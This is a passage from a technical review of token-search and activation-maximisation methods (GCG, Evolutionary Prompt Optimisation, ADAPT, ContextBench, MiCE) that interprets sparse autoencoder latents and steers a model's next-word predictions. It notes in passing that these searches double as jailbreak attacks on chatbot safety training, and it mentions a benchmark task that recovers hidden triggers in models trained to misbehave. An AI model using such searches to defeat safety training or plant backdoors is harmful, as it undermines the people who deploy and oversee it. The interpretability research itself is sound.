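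A closer example is *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025), which studies reward models, networks that score a chatbot's answers. It keeps the user's prompt fixed and searches for the answers with the highest and lowest scores. Its target is again an output rather than an internal feature. The paper also found that answers stressing that the question was subjective scored highly whether the prompt asked about the best or the worst of something, but especially for the worst. Comparing contexts in this way would also be useful for a neuron, because if the best replacement for "bank" stays the same when the rest of the sentence changes, the result probably has little to do with that sentence.

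### From neurons to sparse autoencoder latents

Thompson and colleagues recommended trying sparse autoencoder latents as targets in future work, because a target that responds to only one thing should give clearer texts. Shabalin and colleagues tried this later in 2024 with GPT-2 Small and the first version of Gemma 2B.

The version for Gemma runs for 750 iterations with 128 candidates for each of eight positions, or 768,000 candidates in all, ten times as many as before. It also chooses replacements differently, drawing each new token from the model's predictions given the preceding text, restricted to the gradient's shortlist four-fifths of the time. Sometimes it replaces several tokens at once or moves a token to another position, which gives it some chance of escaping the two-token trap.

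For the GPT-2 latent about legalising drugs, the first attempt produced a mostly readable text that activated the latent more than any corpus example did. But the corpus had only about 3 million tokens, so this was an easier comparison than the one with 500 million. On Gemma, the optimised texts usually matched what the corpus examples suggested. They corrected that interpretation for one latent, which had seemed to detect prohibitions but whose optimised texts were mainly about meetings.

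Other results were less informative. The texts that most strongly activated a latent that detects "quite" mostly repeated the word, so Shabalin and colleagues showed more fluent texts that activated it less. For a latent that detects repeated tokens, the search produced a text containing the fragment "shenan", which did not repeat. Shabalin and colleagues suspected that the fragment raised the score directly, without any repetition.

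The score they maximised makes this more likely. They measured how far the model's activations pointed along the latent's direction, leaving out the sparse autoencoder's bias and scaling. A text can therefore score highly without strongly activating the latent. Cardoso and colleagues describe the texts as moderately interpretable, which seems fair. To explain a response in a particular sentence, a search should maximise the latent's actual activation, so that the original and the replacement are on the same scale.

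## Why token search gets stuck on latents in Gemma 2 2B

Some sparse autoencoder latents respond to only one token in the vocabulary. A search that starts from other tokens may have nothing to guide it towards that token, because almost every swap leaves the latent inactive. Latents also overlap, so a text about something else can activate a latent weakly and lead the search in the wrong direction. Cardoso and colleagues designed ADAPT with these problems in mind and tested it on Gemma 2 2B. They also wanted it to be quick, because feature visualisation needs a new search for every latent, whereas an attacker can spend hours finding a text that breaks a chatbot's safety training and then reuse it many times.

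### How ADAPT searches

ADAPT starts with a beam search, which grows many short texts in parallel and keeps the best ones at each step. The texts begin as single tokens, in three separate groups. Each step adds tokens to which the model assigns high probability, either at the end of a text or in the middle. Adding tokens in the middle lets the search improve the words before the readout position while keeping the readout on the same token.

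The best texts then go through 25 iterations of swaps.

1. Choose at random between two sources of replacement tokens, the gradient shortlist and the model's own predictions.
2. Make 32 candidates from each text and measure their activations.
3. Keep two texts from each group, including the group's best so far.
4. Give the remaining places to the candidates that improve most on their group's previous best, with a limit on how many places one group can take.

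The population has ten texts when the search chooses the next swaps using the gradient, and twenty when it uses the model's predictions, which take less compute. The guaranteed places prevent one successful text from taking over the population, as a single child can in Evolutionary Prompt Optimisation.

The fluency penalty grows during the run. At iteration $t$ its weight is

$$\lambda_t=\frac{\lambda_{\max}}{1+e^{-\kappa(t-t_{\text{mid}})}},$$

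where $\lambda_{\max}$ is 3, $t_{\text{mid}}$ is the iteration at which the weight reaches half its maximum, and $\kappa$ sets how steeply it rises. With a midpoint of 12 and a steepness of 0.5 (values chosen for illustration), the weight is about 0.01 at the first iteration, 1.5 at the twelfth and almost 3 at the last. The penalty can also ignore any text below a chosen cross-entropy. The search can therefore look for a strong trigger first and make the text more fluent later.

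### Results on 486 latents

Cardoso and colleagues took 486 latents from six layers. They sorted the latents by how often they fire, how narrow a stretch of text they fire on and how many different tokens activate them, following a scheme from *ContextBench*. Three levels of each property make 27 bins. The paper reports four latents per bin, which would make 108 per layer, but its totals of 81 per layer and 486 overall imply three.

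They divided each optimised text's activation by that of the best corpus example on Neuronpedia. That corpus is probably small. Neuronpedia lists 36,864 passages of 128 tokens for layer 16, about 4.7 million tokens in total, and its page for a latent in layer 24 gives the same figure. A latent that fires on 0.001% of tokens would fire about 47 times in that corpus. Beating its best example is therefore less impressive than beating the best example from the 500 million tokens that Thompson and colleagues searched, but this doesn't affect the comparison between methods.

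Each cell in the table gives the percentage of latents for which the row's method reached a higher activation than the column's method. The beam search is a simplified version of BEAST, an attack method that only adds tokens at the end.

| | Greedy coordinate gradient | Beam search | Evolutionary Prompt Optimisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADAPT | 70.4% | 84.0% | 78.6% |
| Greedy coordinate gradient | – | 56.4% | 63.2% |
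| Beam search | 43.6% | – | 50.2% |

Among the older methods, greedy coordinate gradient did best in the early layers and beam search did slightly better in the last ones. The two tended to fail on different latents, which is a good reason to combine them. ADAPT matched or beat every other method in all six layers.

Some of ADAPT's advantage may come from testing more candidates. Greedy coordinate gradient improved six texts separately for 50 iterations with 32 candidates each, or 9,600 candidates per latent. ADAPT's main loop tests between 8,000 and 16,000. If each group's beam search keeps 30 texts, extends each in 32 ways and runs for ten steps, the beam searches together add almost 29,000 more. The number of candidates can't be the whole explanation, though, because the plain beam search tested about 41,000 and still did worse than ADAPT on most latents.

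The comparison put Evolutionary Prompt Optimisation at a greater disadvantage. It tested 9,600 candidates, an eighth of the number in Thompson and colleagues' runs. Cardoso and colleagues acknowledge that some of these candidates were fluent texts, which score poorly when only activation counts. They also note that the method's population tends to fill with minor variations on one text, whereas for their version of greedy coordinate gradient they reported the best of six separate attempts.

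### A benchmark with the opposite order

*ContextBench* compared two of these methods on 102 latents from the same model and got the opposite result. Evolutionary Prompt Optimisation beat greedy coordinate gradient on 92.4% of latents when texts were limited to a cross-entropy between 3 and 9. This limit favours Evolutionary Prompt Optimisation, which optimises fluency, and greedy coordinate gradient had no acceptable text for about a fifth of the latents. But the limit doesn't fully explain the result, because without it Evolutionary Prompt Optimisation's texts still averaged 3.33 times the best corpus activation, compared with 2.18 times for greedy coordinate gradient's.

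The set-ups differ in several other ways. *ContextBench* ran greedy coordinate gradient with one text instead of six. All its latents came from layer 15 or above, where Cardoso and colleagues also found that the method did worse. Its texts had 36 tokens instead of about ten, started from real web text, and could activate the latent at any token. When the target was the mean activation over all tokens, greedy coordinate gradient won on 68.4% of latents.

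The two studies don't establish which of these methods is better for latents in general. The number of separate attempts, the layer and the place of measurement may matter as much as the choice of method.

### What the gradient estimate gets right

A shortlist is useful only if the gradient estimate tends to rank good swaps near the top. To test this, Cardoso and colleagues took the most and least successful of the six searches for each of 50 latents of varied difficulty. They generated 64 new candidates from the texts along these searches using the gradient estimate, and another 64 using the model's own predictions. They then checked where the gradient estimate ranked the swaps that raised the activation.

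Among the gradient's shortlisted candidates, swapping in a highly ranked token was hardly more likely to help than swapping in a lower-ranked one. But when a highly ranked token did help, it often helped a lot, so the top ranks accounted for a disproportionate share of the total gain.

The estimate is better than chance at choosing a shortlist but poor at ordering the tokens on it. The improvements were spread evenly across the ranks, but every candidate came from the top 1,024 tokens for its position, or the top 0.4% of Gemma 2's vocabulary of about 256,000. When Cardoso and colleagues drew tokens at random from the entire vocabulary, more of the improvements came from the better ranks.

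The improving swaps that came from the model's own predictions were most common among tokens that the gradient ranked very high or very low. The low-ranked tokens were mostly punctuation and formatting. A search that used only the gradient shortlist would hardly ever try them, which supports ADAPT's use of both the gradient and the model's predictions.

*GlitchMiner* (2024), which searches for tokens that language models mishandle, argues that earlier methods compensate for errors in the estimate by testing large batches. It considers only tokens whose word vectors are close to the current token's, where the estimate is more reliable. This may not suit a latent that responds to a single token, because the search would have to reach that token through neighbours that don't activate the latent. The averaging in *Automatically Auditing Large Language Models via Discrete Optimization* is partly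 meant to make the estimate more accurate for distant tokens.

Token search also gets stuck when a latent is silent. The function $\sigma$ sets the latent's low values to zero, so the gradient of its final activation is zero and every swap gets the same estimate. A search can avoid this by maximising the value before $\sigma$, which still shows whether a swap brings the latent closer to firing.

### The same start, different results

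Even with a good estimate, the search would depend partly on chance, because greedy coordinate gradient tests only a random sample of the shortlisted swaps. Cardoso and colleagues measured the effect of this randomness on 50 latents from the last three layers they studied, in a sample weighted towards difficult latents. They ran three searches from the same fluent, model-generated text and three from the same string of random tokens.

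Across sets of three runs with the same start and settings, the highest and lowest final activations differed by a median of 20% of the best corpus activation. If the best corpus example reaches 50, that gap would typically be about 10. Someone who ran the search only once could easily mistake the result of an unlucky run for the latent's maximum activation.

The fluent start reached a higher activation than the random one in 62% of configurations. If each latent counts as one configuration, that is 31 of 50, and chance alone would produce a result at least that high about 6% of the time. The comparison also used only one text of each kind, and these were the starts with the best and worst average results in the main experiment, so the difference could come from something else about the two texts. Showing that fluency itself helps would require many more starts of both kinds.

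ADAPT's separate groups are meant to keep the search from getting stuck. Thompson and colleagues used restarts for the same purpose, but their restarts discarded most of the population.

### Whether fluency helps

Cardoso and colleagues doubt that fluency matters as much for latents as it does for attacks on chatbots. An attacker wants fluent text partly because filters can catch gibberish, but a researcher studying a latent has no filter to get past. Many different internal changes can also produce a harmful answer, whereas a search for a latent specifies exactly which internal response to raise. They conclude that this target makes the result specific even without a fluency penalty.

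Fluency could still help by guiding the search away from poor regions or by making the final text easier to understand. The first possibility was tested by adding a constant fluency penalty to greedy coordinate gradient, with weights of 0.3, 1, 3 and 9. Higher weights led to lower activations across the 50 difficult latents. This is evidence against a strong penalty throughout the run, but not against ADAPT's penalty, which is weak at first.

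*Prompts have evil twins* (2023) reports a similar problem in a search with a different goal, which was to find a prompt that would affect a model in the same way as a given original. A fluency penalty made the match worse, and restricting the search to common English tokens didn't improve it.

To test the second possibility, three raters, one of them an author of the paper, judged texts for the 50 difficult latents and for ten others where a search had beaten the best corpus example. For each latent, the raters saw an explanation written by the authors, the strongest corpus examples, and three optimised texts in random order. They used a scale from 1 (no visible pattern) to 5 (an obvious pattern that matched the corpus examples). The raters agreed moderately well (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.650, where 1 is perfect agreement).

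Plain greedy coordinate gradient and the version with a penalty weight of 1 received very similar scores. ADAPT's texts scored significantly higher than both, although the reported test statistic is too large for 60 paired latents. The test must have counted several ratings of the same latent as separate observations, which makes the p-value too small. For plain greedy coordinate gradient, activation correlated with rating at 0.645, so it accounts for about 42% of the variation in ratings. The texts that beat the best corpus example were nearly all easy to interpret, but the relationship was less clear at lower activations.

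These ratings measure how well people recognise a pattern that someone has already explained to them, which is easier than discovering it from the optimised text alone. The scale also penalises new discoveries, because a text with a clear pattern that differs from the corpus examples scores at most 4. A text that corrected a misleading corpus explanation could score even lower, although such corrections are one of the main reasons to use optimisation.

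The argument about specificity also has a gap, because maximising a latent specifies which response to raise but not what in the text should raise it. In Shabalin and colleagues' search for a latent that detects repeated tokens, for example, the unrepeated fragment "shenan" may have raised the score. Cardoso and colleagues themselves note that overlapping latents can interfere with each other, especially at low activations.

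On balance, the evidence suggests that a constant penalty does little to make free-standing texts more interpretable and can reduce their activation. It doesn't settle whether a late penalty helps, because ADAPT differs from greedy coordinate gradient in many other ways. In a fixed sentence, the penalty is also meant to find a replacement that someone might have written there.

### Exciting two latents with one text

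ADAPT can also search for a text that excites two latents at the same token. Adding their activations would be the simplest objective, but the search could then raise one latent and ignore the other. Cardoso and colleagues therefore used a combination from Shabalin and colleagues,

$$\bigl(a^{0.1}+b^{0.1}\bigr)^{10},$$

where $a$ and $b$ are the two activations. It strongly favours texts that excite both.

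| Activations | Sum | Combined score |
|---|---|---|
| 10 and 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 9 and 1 | 10 | about 3,260 |
| 5 and 5 | 10 | 5,120 |

Shabalin and colleagues first added a constant to each activation and set any remaining negative values to zero. The constant lets the search make progress on a latent that is slightly below zero. They also had to make the fluency penalty very weak, and even then neither latent reached its own maximum.

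ADAPT worked best when one latent responded to a particular token and the other to a broad topic. For a latent about Marvel films and another about magnets, it produced a text containing "Stark magnet" (Stark is a Marvel hero's surname). When both latents respond only to particular tokens, there may be no token that excites both. Cardoso and colleagues describe this as a brief experiment and show only three pairs of latents, so we can't tell from it how often the method succeeds.

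A joint objective might help explain a response in a particular sentence. In the "bank" example, "teller" could activate the latent for a different reason than the original word did. If the search also had to keep a second latent active, one that responds to buildings, it might favour replacements such as "branch" that share more with "bank". Neither paper tested such an objective.

### Training a model to write the text

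No independent replication of ADAPT seems to have appeared, but a later method avoids the search altogether. De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion*, trained a copy of Qwen3.6-27B, an open model from Alibaba, to write texts that excite a given direction in the original model. They first trained it on pairs of directions and matching texts. They then used reinforcement learning, rewarding the copy when the original model's activations on its text pointed in the right direction. The score for a text $x$ and a direction $v$ was

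$$\max_i \cos\bigl(v,h_i(x)\bigr),$$

where $h_i(x)$ is the original model's list of activations at token $i$.

The trained writer matched activations from unseen web pages better than greedy coordinate gradient, Evolutionary Prompt Optimisation or a search of 10 million corpus tokens. For each target, greedy coordinate gradient took 82 times as much computing time as generating 64 texts with the trained writer, and Evolutionary Prompt Optimisation took 280 times as much. These figures exclude the computing time used to train the writer. Training makes sense only if a researcher has many directions to study in the same model.

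The results also suggest that token search partly causes the conflict between fluency and activation. Choosing the best of 64 generated texts instead of a single one raised the cosine similarity from 0.80 to 0.87 without making the text less fluent. Another language model assigned slightly higher probability to the texts than to the passages whose activations they were meant to match.

Latents were harder for the method of De Schamphelaere and colleagues. Eight generated texts were enough to activate 89% of the sparse autoencoder latents held out from training, and on 30% of latents they beat the strongest corpus example. But the method never activated 6.5% of the held-out latents, and a language model described latents less well from the generated texts than from corpus passages. De Schamphelaere and colleagues did not compare their method with ADAPT. Their writer also produces whole texts.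 It could perhaps learn to fill a gap if training gave it the prefix and suffix and scored the completed sentence, but this is untested.

### What a fixed sentence would change

ADAPT optimises whole texts, so we can only infer how its results apply to a fixed prefix and suffix. The most obvious advantage of a fixed context is that the search can start from the original words, which are fluent and usually already activate the latent, since that response is what the researcher wants to explain. An active latent would give the search a useful gradient from the start. The original words could still be a poor starting point if every single-token swap lowers the activation, so it would be sensible to try a few other spans as well.

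The search space is also much smaller. Testing every token in Gemma 2's vocabulary at one free position would take about 36 minutes at 9,600 candidates per 80 seconds, which is roughly the speed of Cardoso and colleagues' runs. Because this test can't get stuck, it would distinguish a failed search from a sentence in which no replacement would activate the latent more strongly, two cases that otherwise look the same.

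Sometimes no replacement raises the activation much. If a latent responds only to the token "syn" and the readout is at "cheque", no word in place of "bank" will activate it, because the token at the readout never changes. If a latent responds to a broad topic, the fixed words may already produce most of the activation and leave little for the free span to add.

A beam search that adds tokens at the end of the text can't be used when the suffix is fixed. The search could still build a span from left to right in the gap before the suffix and measure each attempt with the suffix attached. In a left-to-right model, one run would give both the latent's activation in the suffix and the predictions for the next token in the span. But unfinished spans could be misleading. "She walked to the nearest to deposit the cheque" may activate the latent only weakly, even if "nearest teller" would activate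 it strongly, so the search might discard "nearest". Starting with a complete span and changing words within it, as ADAPT does after its beam search, would avoid this problem.

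## Rewriting one sentence inside a fixed story

One published test, the story task in *ContextBench*, keeps the surrounding text fixed. A short story stops just before its last word, and the search may rewrite one sentence in the middle. The sentences before that one are the prefix, the rewritten sentence is the free span, and the text after it, up to the missing word, is the suffix. The readout position is the last token of the suffix.

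The target is the model's next word, not an internal feature. Each story has a source word, which is the natural ending with the original sentence in place, and a target word, which the new sentence should make more likely. The score is the difference between the two words' logits, the raw scores that a model gives to tokens before it converts them to probabilities:

$$D(z)=\ell_{\text{target}}-\ell_{\text{source}}=\log\frac{P(\text{target}\mid p,z,s)}{P(\text{source}\mid p,z,s)} .$$

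A rewrite's improvement is $D(z)-D(z_0)$, where $z_0$ is the original sentence. An improvement of 3 multiplies the odds of the target word against the source word by $e^3$, or about 20.

The score depends only on the ratio of the target word's probability to the source word's, so a sentence that confuses the model can score well. For example, if a rewrite lowers the source word's probability from 20% to 0.1% and the target word's from 1% to 0.5%, the score rises by 4.6 even though the target word has become less likely.

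This target, the difference between two logits, is similar to an internal feature. Apart from some rescaling, each logit is a weighted sum of the last layer's activations at the readout position, so the difference between two logits is the strength of a direction in those activations. The same search could run on a latent without much change. But here the researcher builds the direction from two words whose meanings are already known, so the task tests whether a search can steer a prediction by rewriting one sentence in a fixed story. It does not test whether the search can reveal what an unknown feature detects.

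The benchmark lists 500 stories, but each handwritten story has five possible target words, so there are probably 100 different stories. The main results use only the first target word for each. Some stories test for biased predictions. In one, Tanya negotiates firmly with a client, and the missing word describes her male colleagues' opinion of her approach. The source word is "fair" and the target word is "inept".

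### The hiker and the healthcare plan

The paper illustrates the task with two stories. In one, Max tries a new mountain trail that is steep and rocky, and the story stops after he reaches the summit. In the other, a young politician proposes a healthcare plan, and economic experts assess it.

| Source word → target word | Original sentence | Sentence found by the search |
|---|---|---|
| "triumphant" → "injured" | "He checked the weather forecast and packed extra water" | "He checked the weather meticulously yet chose unsuitable gear" |
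| "sound" → "rash" | "He had worked with policy researchers and studied similar systems internationally" | "Quality had pictures with shingles indeed is predominance plus fever headache" |

Both searches started from the original story and used Evolutionary Prompt Optimisation, Thompson and colleagues' method, which changes one token at a time. The results still show traces of the original. The hiking sentence keeps "He checked the weather" and replaces the other five words one for one. The healthcare sentence has the same number of words as the original but keeps only "had" and "with" in place.

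The hiking edit makes sense to a reader because a badly equipped hiker is more likely to get hurt. The contrast between packing water and choosing unsuitable gear suggests that the model's prediction depends on how well Max prepared.

It is less clear what the edit explains about the original story. The model may have favoured "triumphant" because Max packed extra water, or because he reached the summit, which is part of the fixed text. Testing an unrelated sentence in the same place would help distinguish these explanations. The scores below are invented.

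| Sentence in the middle | Score for "injured" over "triumphant" (invented) |
|---|---|
| Original sentence | −3.0 |
| "He left early and drove there with his sister" | −2.8 |
| "He checked the weather forecast yet packed extra water" | −2.4 |
| Sentence found by the search | +1.0 |

With these numbers, the search improves the score by 4.0, but the original sentence accounts for only 0.2 of the preference for "triumphant". The edit would show what could make the model predict an injury, but it would explain little about why the model predicted triumph. If the unrelated sentence scored −0.5 instead, the original sentence would account for 2.5, and Max's preparation could plausibly explain the prediction. The published scores compare each rewrite only with the original, so they can't distinguish these two cases.

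The third row tests the word "yet", which might produce some of the improvement even without the gear. Because the search replaced words one for one, a researcher could undo each replacement separately and see how much of the improvement disappears.

The healthcare edit explains even less because it relies on the medical sense of "rash". The original sentence had nothing to do with illness, so the edit doesn't show why policy research and foreign comparisons led the model to predict "sound". The edited sentence is also ungrammatical, since experts could find "a rash" but could not find a plan "to be rash" in the medical sense. The score doesn't reflect this because both meanings share one token.

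The benchmark's other target words for this story could provide a better test if they include near-synonyms of "rash", such as "hasty" or "reckless". A sentence about a badly prepared plan should make several of these words more likely, whereas a sentence about shingles should do so only for "rash". Optimising the average across these words from the start would remove most of the reward for the medical meaning. An internal feature has no list of synonyms to check, so a researcher would have to inspect the replacement sentence and try others that share only one of its meanings.

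The penalty for each changed word, described earlier for keeping spans close to the original, would also count against the healthcare edit, which changes nine words while the hiking edit changes five. But it would not rule out a healthcare edit, because a single word such as "shingles" might be enough to trigger the medical meaning.

### Letting a language model rewrite the sentence

To reach sentences that single-token swaps can't, *ContextBench* introduces two variants of Evolutionary Prompt Optimisation that occasionally make larger changes.

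EPO-Assist uses GPT-4o, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, to write new candidates. Every 50 steps, GPT-4o receives the search's current texts, plus the fixed sentences if the text is a story, and proposes alternatives. It is instructed to make some proposals that only repair the grammar, some that keep the apparent trigger words and change the rest, and some that start afresh. The proposals then join the ordinary search, which continues swapping tokens and measuring the result. The search can use the gradient to find a useful word such as "unsuitable", and GPT-4o can build a readable sentence around it.

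EPO-Inpainting uses the bidirectional model LLaDA to fill in masked tokens. The method first works out which tokens contribute most to the target. This is easy when the target is a latent's mean activation over a text of $n$ tokens,

$$\bar f=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}f_i ,$$

because each token's share is simply its own activation $f_i$ divided by $n$. The method freezes the tokens with the largest shares, along with a few others chosen at random to preserve the sentence structure, and LLaDA refills the rest. This happens every 15 steps.

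In a run of 150 steps, which takes about 160 seconds on one graphics card, LLaDA adds about 6 seconds and GPT-4o about 20.

Freezing tokens this way is almost the opposite of fixing a prefix and suffix. Suppose a latent for dealings with banks is most active at "bank", "deposit" and "cheque" in "She walked to the bank to deposit the cheque". EPO-Inpainting would keep those three words and rewrite the rest, which might give "Each morning the village bank would deposit another cheque". Context-conditioned activation maximisation would keep the rest of the original sentence and change "bank". It also keeps the same words fixed throughout, as chosen by the researcher, whereas EPO-Inpainting chooses which words to freeze again at every refill, so its final text may contain none of the original words.

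Choosing tokens by their activation can also discard the words that caused that activation. If the latent is active at "cheque" because of "deposit", the method could keep "cheque" and discard "deposit".

LLaDA itself would still suit a fixed context well, because it could keep the researcher's prefix and suffix unchanged and refill only the unfrozen part of the span. *ContextBench* didn't try this on the stories. It left EPO-Inpainting out of that task because a difference between two logits at the end of a story doesn't give each token a separate score.

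### Shortcuts

The medical "rash" is one of several ways a search can satisfy the objective without explaining anything. The simplest is to put the target word into the sentence, since language models tend to repeat words from the preceding text. *ContextBench* reports this with Evolutionary Prompt Optimisation, and three of the four sentences shown for EPO-Assist also contain the target word. For the healthcare plan, EPO-Assist produced "Many criticized the politician's proposals as rash and thoughtless." For a story in which Mrs. Chen's tomato garden should end up "dead", it generated a sentence about a swarm of dead bees. For a boy who should end the summer with "less" money, it generated one in which unplanned costs left him with "less than anticipated".

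These sentences are fluent and fit the story, which makes the shortcut harder to notice than a list of symptoms. They may also work partly through their meaning, since a critic who calls a plan rash gives the model a reason to expect experts to agree. One could test this by replacing "rash" with "reckless" and measuring how much of the improvement remains.

For "dog", Thompson and colleagues rejected any text containing the target word. That rule would have excluded all three sentences but not the one about shingles.

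Another shortcut is to reverse the story with a single word. In a story about home security, the search added "however" to the end of "He installed new locks and an advanced alarm system", and the likely next word changed from "secure" to "vulnerable". The edit is small and readable, but it would probably work after almost any reassuring sentence, so we learn how the model handles "however" but little about how it handles the locks.

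The paper argues that some shortcuts are informative. If a latent responds to a word's spelling and not its meaning, a text that exploits the spelling reveals a real property of the latent. This is a fair point about global explanations, but it doesn't help much with the stories, where everybody already knows that "rash" has two meanings. Nor does a shortcut explain the response to the original sentence. The paper relies on manual inspection to separate informative shortcuts from artefacts, so we can't tell from the score alone how many of the successful rewrites are informative.

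### How the methods did on the stories

*ContextBench* first appeared in June 2025, with a revised version at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2026. The first version gives detailed results for 66 stories. It compares Evolutionary Prompt Optimisation and EPO-Assist with greedy coordinate gradient, a human-written sentence, and sentences from GPT-4o. GPT-4o received the story and the target word but no information from inside the model.

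Only sentences with a cross-entropy between 3 and 9 counted. Greedy coordinate gradient, which has no fluency penalty, never produced one. GPT-4o did best under this rule, outscoring Evolutionary Prompt Optimisation (EPO) on 72.7% of stories, EPO-Assist on 68.2% and the person on 92.4%. EPO-Assist outscored EPO on 60.6% (40 of the 66 stories), which is not far from what chance could produce. EPO outscored the person on 59.1%.

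The average improvements suggest a different order.

| Method | Attempts per story | Average improvement, all attempts | Average improvement, best acceptable attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolutionary Prompt Optimisation | 10.8 | 1.03 | 3.91 |
| EPO-Assist | 8.0 | 0.86 | 3.07 |
| GPT-4o | 6.8 | 1.36 | 3.52 |
| Person | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The plain search has the highest figure in the last column, yet it lost most of its direct comparisons with GPT-4o and EPO-Assist. Both results could be correct if it won by large margins and lost by small ones. But the plain search never found an acceptable sentence for the story about Tanya, according to a caption in the same version, while the table of averages includes a result for all 66 stories. Some of the averages may therefore include sentences outside the accepted range, so the direct comparisons are probably more reliable.

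The last column makes the other methods' lead over the person look much larger than it is, because the person had one attempt at each story while the other methods kept their best of about seven to eleven. Averaged over all attempts, GPT-4o's sentences multiplied the odds of the target word by 3.9, the plain search's by 2.8 and the person's by 1.6.

Some sentences written by people moved the model's prediction the wrong way, by as much as 5.9. The worst of GPT-4o's acceptable sentences moved it the wrong way by 5.7. A sentence that a reader thinks should change the ending may not change the model's prediction, which is a good reason to measure the effect of each replacement.

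It is uncertain how much of EPO-Assist's lead over the plain search comes from the gradient. The first version attributes the lead to the gradient, on the grounds that the assisting model, unlike the GPT-4o baseline, wasn't given the target word. But the instructions printed in that version include the word. The revised instructions describe it as unknown, although GPT-4o might still infer it from the candidates it receives.

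The choice of assistant affects the balance between strength and fluency. With GPT-4o, EPO-Assist's outputs had a mean cross-entropy of 8.46, close to the upper limit, and a mean improvement of 2.18. With the smaller GPT-4o-mini, these means fell to 5.38 and 1.71. The rewrites from GPT-4o-mini favoured fluency, while those from GPT-4o stayed closer to the texts found using the gradient. When only sentences within the accepted range counted, the GPT-4o-mini version won 60% of the comparisons, mainly because more of its sentences qualified.

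### What counts as fluent

Cross-entropies of 3 and 9 correspond to perplexities of about 20 and 8,100. *ContextBench* chose these limits to match the range in text written by people. The upper limit is much looser than the limit of 6 that Thompson and colleagues used, and it is almost five standard deviations above the average they measured for twelve-token slices of ordinary text. This comparison is rough because the two papers used different models and lengths of text.

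The lower limit is meant to exclude repetition, which language models predict very easily. It may also exclude good sentences. If a story has prepared the reader for a sentence, its words can be easy to predict without any repetition, and such replacements would fit best between a fixed prefix and suffix.

The revised version reports a test of whether cross-entropy measures fluency. Five people rated 80 rewritten sentences, 20 from each of four methods, on a scale from 0 (completely unnatural) to 5 (perfectly natural). Their average score was highly reliable (intraclass correlation 0.95) and closely tracked negative cross-entropy (rank correlation 0.94). One of the four methods was EPO-Inpainting, even though it was not part of the main story task.

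The correlation is strong evidence that cross-entropy can separate clean sentences from garbled ones. Part of it probably reflects the gap between methods, since the sample includes methods as different as GPT-4o and a token search, and it could be weaker among sentences that are all fairly readable. The raters judged whether a sentence was natural, not whether it suited its story or used the target word in the right sense, so a well-written sentence about shingles would have earned a high rating.

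(The paper also prints the fluency term with the wrong sign. Read literally, minimising the published objective would reward improbable text. The explanation around it makes the intention clear.)

### Latents without a fixed context

Internal features are the target in another part of the benchmark, which covers 205 sparse autoencoder latents from Gemma 2 2B and a Llama model from Meta. Here the search writes a whole text and nothing is fixed. (The benchmark's remaining task uses models trained to misbehave when a hidden trigger appears, and asks each method to recover the trigger.)

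The researchers chose latents by hand to vary along the three axes that Cardoso and colleagues later reused: density, vocabulary diversity and locality.

| Axis | Lowest level | Middle level | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Density | Active on less than 0.1% of tokens | 0.1% to 0.5% | Above 0.5% |
| Vocabulary diversity | One token, such as "off" | A group of words, such as pronouns | Many related expressions, such as those of a joyful mood |
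| Locality | A single token, such as "?" | A phrase or sentence, such as a question starting with "Why" | A whole passage, such as text in French |

Detailed results are available for the 102 Gemma latents. The figures below come from the first version and show the activation of each method's best acceptable text divided by the highest activation Neuronpedia records for the latent.

| Method | Latents with an acceptable text | Mean | Median |
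|---|---|---|---|
| Evolutionary Prompt Optimisation | 101 | 4.03 | 2.40 |
| EPO-Assist | 101 | 4.32 | 2.81 |
| EPO-Inpainting | 101 | 4.72 | 2.72 |
| Greedy coordinate gradient | 80 | 2.39 | 1.44 |
| GPT-4o | 75 | 0.70 | 0.77 |
| Corpus examples | 99 | 1.39 | 1.00 |

The medians are more reliable than the means. The corpus examples should score about 1, and their mean is higher only because a single latent scored 35. Without that latent, the mean would be about 1.05.

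EPO-Inpainting reached a higher activation than the plain search on 59.8% of latents, and EPO-Assist did so on 56.9%. A split at least as uneven as 59.8% would occur by chance about 6% of the time, so the evidence that refilling increases activation is modest.

GPT-4o did much worse here than on the stories. It beat the plain search on only 2.9% of latents, even though it was given Neuronpedia's description of each latent and the strongest corpus examples. Some of its losses were on the 27 latents for which none of its texts fell within the accepted range, presumably because its sentences were too predictable. But even its acceptable texts usually fell short of the best corpus example. For one latent, the description misled GPT-4o, and the gradient searches found that the latent mostly responds to the number "1".

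The reversal occurs because the target in a story is a word, and a capable language model can produce the kind of sentence that leads to "injured". A latent has at most a description, which may be wrong, so measuring the activation is much more valuable. Explaining a latent's response inside a particular text combines the fixed context of the story task with the unknown target of the latent task. GPT-4o or LLaDA could help by proposing sentences that fit the context, provided that the search measures the latent's activation on every proposal.

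Vocabulary diversity made the most difference of the three axes. The gradient searches improved most over the corpus on latents with many possible triggers, perhaps because an optimised text can contain several of them at once. All methods did better on latents that respond to a phrase or sentence than on those that respond to a single token, and the plain search did best at medium density. These patterns are tentative because 13 of the 27 combinations of levels contain only two latents.

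A fixed sentence leaves less room to pack triggers together, so the advantage on diverse latents might shrink. The middle level of locality looks most promising for a search inside a fixed text. For example, a latent for questions starting with "Why" can be active several words after "Why", so a researcher can change the opening word and measure the latent's activation on a later word that stays the same.

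*ContextBench* describes its experiments as the first use of such techniques on sparse autoencoder latents, but Shabalin and colleagues had already applied Evolutionary Prompt Optimisation to latents in 2024. The benchmark adds a much larger and more varied set of latents for comparing the methods.

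## Other ways to explain one input: minimal edits, matching inputs and circuits

The story task in *ContextBench* gives a sentence a higher score the further it moves the model's prediction. Someone who wants to know why the model predicted "triumphant" might learn more from the smallest change to the text that would have made it predict "injured". Ross, Marasović and Peters (2020), in *Explaining NLP Models via Minimal Contrastive Editing (MiCE)*, search for such changes.

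MiCE starts from the observation that people usually explain why one thing happened instead of another. In one example, a model reads a letter and is asked how Ann and her children will travel to Linda's home. According to the letter, Linda will meet them "at the train station", and the model answers "by train". To explain why it didn't answer "on foot", MiCE changes the letter so that Linda will meet them "at your home on foot", and the model's answer changes. Explaining why the model didn't answer "by car" would take a different edit.

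### How MiCE finds a small edit

MiCE first trains an editor, a version of Google's T5 model, which fills gaps in text. In each training text, MiCE blanks out the 20% to 55% of tokens with the largest gradients, the ones that the classifier's output is most sensitive to. The editor learns to restore them from the remaining text and the label. MiCE then edits a new text as follows.

1. Blank out a share of the tokens, again choosing those with the largest gradients.
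2. Put the desired label in front of the text and let the editor fill the gaps in 15 ways.
3. Run the classifier on all 15 versions.
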